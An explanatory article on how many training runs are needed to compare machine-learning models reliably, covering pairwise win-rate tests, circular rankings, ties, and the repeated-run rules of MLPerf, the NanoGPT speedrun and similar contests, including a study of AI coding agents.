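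Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs of each model, which should detect a true 75% win rate 95% of the time. The 29 comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in 29 separate pairs uses less information. A has to win at least 20 of the 29 pairs to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level, and a model with a true win rate of 75% reaches 20 wins about 83% of the time.

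The rule is much less reliable with the number of runs most researchers can do. With three pairs, A passes if it wins all of them, but an equally good model would do this one time in eight. With ten pairs, A has to win at least nine, which a model with a true win rate of 75% does only 24% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons can also go in a circle. Suppose three models each have three equally likely scores:

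- X scores 2, 4 or 9.
- Y scores 1, 6 or 8.
- Z scores 3, 5 or 7.

X beats Y in five of the nine pairings, Y beats Z in five of nine, and Z beats X in five of nine, so each model loses to one of the others more often than it wins. All three have a mean of 5 and an average rank of 2, but X and Y each come first 10 times in 27, while Z comes first only 7 times in 27.

Circles can't occur if the scores are normal and independent, because the model with the higher mean then wins more than half of the pairs. Circles need lopsided distributions, such as those of models that sometimes fail in training. A result from the 1960s shows that, with independent scores, three models can't each beat the next more than about 62% of the time. For longer circles, the limit rises towards 75% but never reaches it, so a rule that accepted only true win rates of 75% or more could never produce a circle.

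When many models are compared, some pairs will pass the 75% threshold by chance. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, but it soon becomes too strict. For competitions with hundreds of entries, they accept that choosing a single winner is partly arbitrary and recommend highlighting every model that can't be distinguished from the best.

Declaring ties, however, can hide real differences between models. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, built a tool that sets a minimum number of seeds for each comparison and declares a tie when reasonable ways of scoring the same outputs disagree. On machine-translation data from 2019, the tool declared a tie in all 14 cases where the choice of scoring reversed the ranking. But 66% of its ties for one language pair were false, as were 88% for another.

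### What do benchmarks require?

Some benchmarks require repeated runs. MLPerf Training measures how quickly a computer system can train a given model to a target quality. The same system needs more steps in some runs than in others because training involves random choices. In a 2021 talk, David Kanter described the solution, which is to run the training several times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest.

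The number of runs depends on the task. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* lists the minimums for version 3.0 as three for a large language model, five for image classification, ten for speech recognition and 40 for outlining structures in medical scans. Dell Technologies explains, for an earlier version, that the numbers differ because the variance differs. If the aim were equal precision, 40 runs instead of five would compensate for a σ about 2.8 times as large. With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves only the median. For version 5.1, AMD's instructions for reproducing its result use ten runs for fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B.

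The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Its rules, in *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the *mean* loss is at or below 3.28, so one lucky run can't set a record. The main rules don't require a similar test for training time, although one record beat the previous one by only 0.3 seconds.

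Contestants don't have to test the loss for changes that only make the code more efficient, because these shouldn't affect what the model learns. Records 22 to 25 used this exemption. One of the record holders later tested them and found that two of the four, and probably all of them, had a mean loss of 3.281, just above the target. The organiser, Keller Jordan, let the records stand because the likely cause was an unrelated change Jordan had made earlier to the shared code. A few repeated runs would have revealed the error.

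*Record submissions*, the rules for OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, has the same exemption. To set a record, other entries must improve on the leader by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error), with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is real.

AI agents make such rules more important because they can try many variations. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts steps instead of time. Results had to meet a statistical threshold, to stop contestants from trying seeds until one happened to work. One agent's result was 2,950 steps, based on 31 runs, and the other's was 2,949 steps, based on eight runs.

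A 1% significance level gives much less protection after thousands of attempts. If an agent tested 1,000 variations whose mean loss was exactly at the target, about ten would pass by luck. The agent can avoid this by choosing a variation using one set of runs, then testing it once on runs with new seeds.
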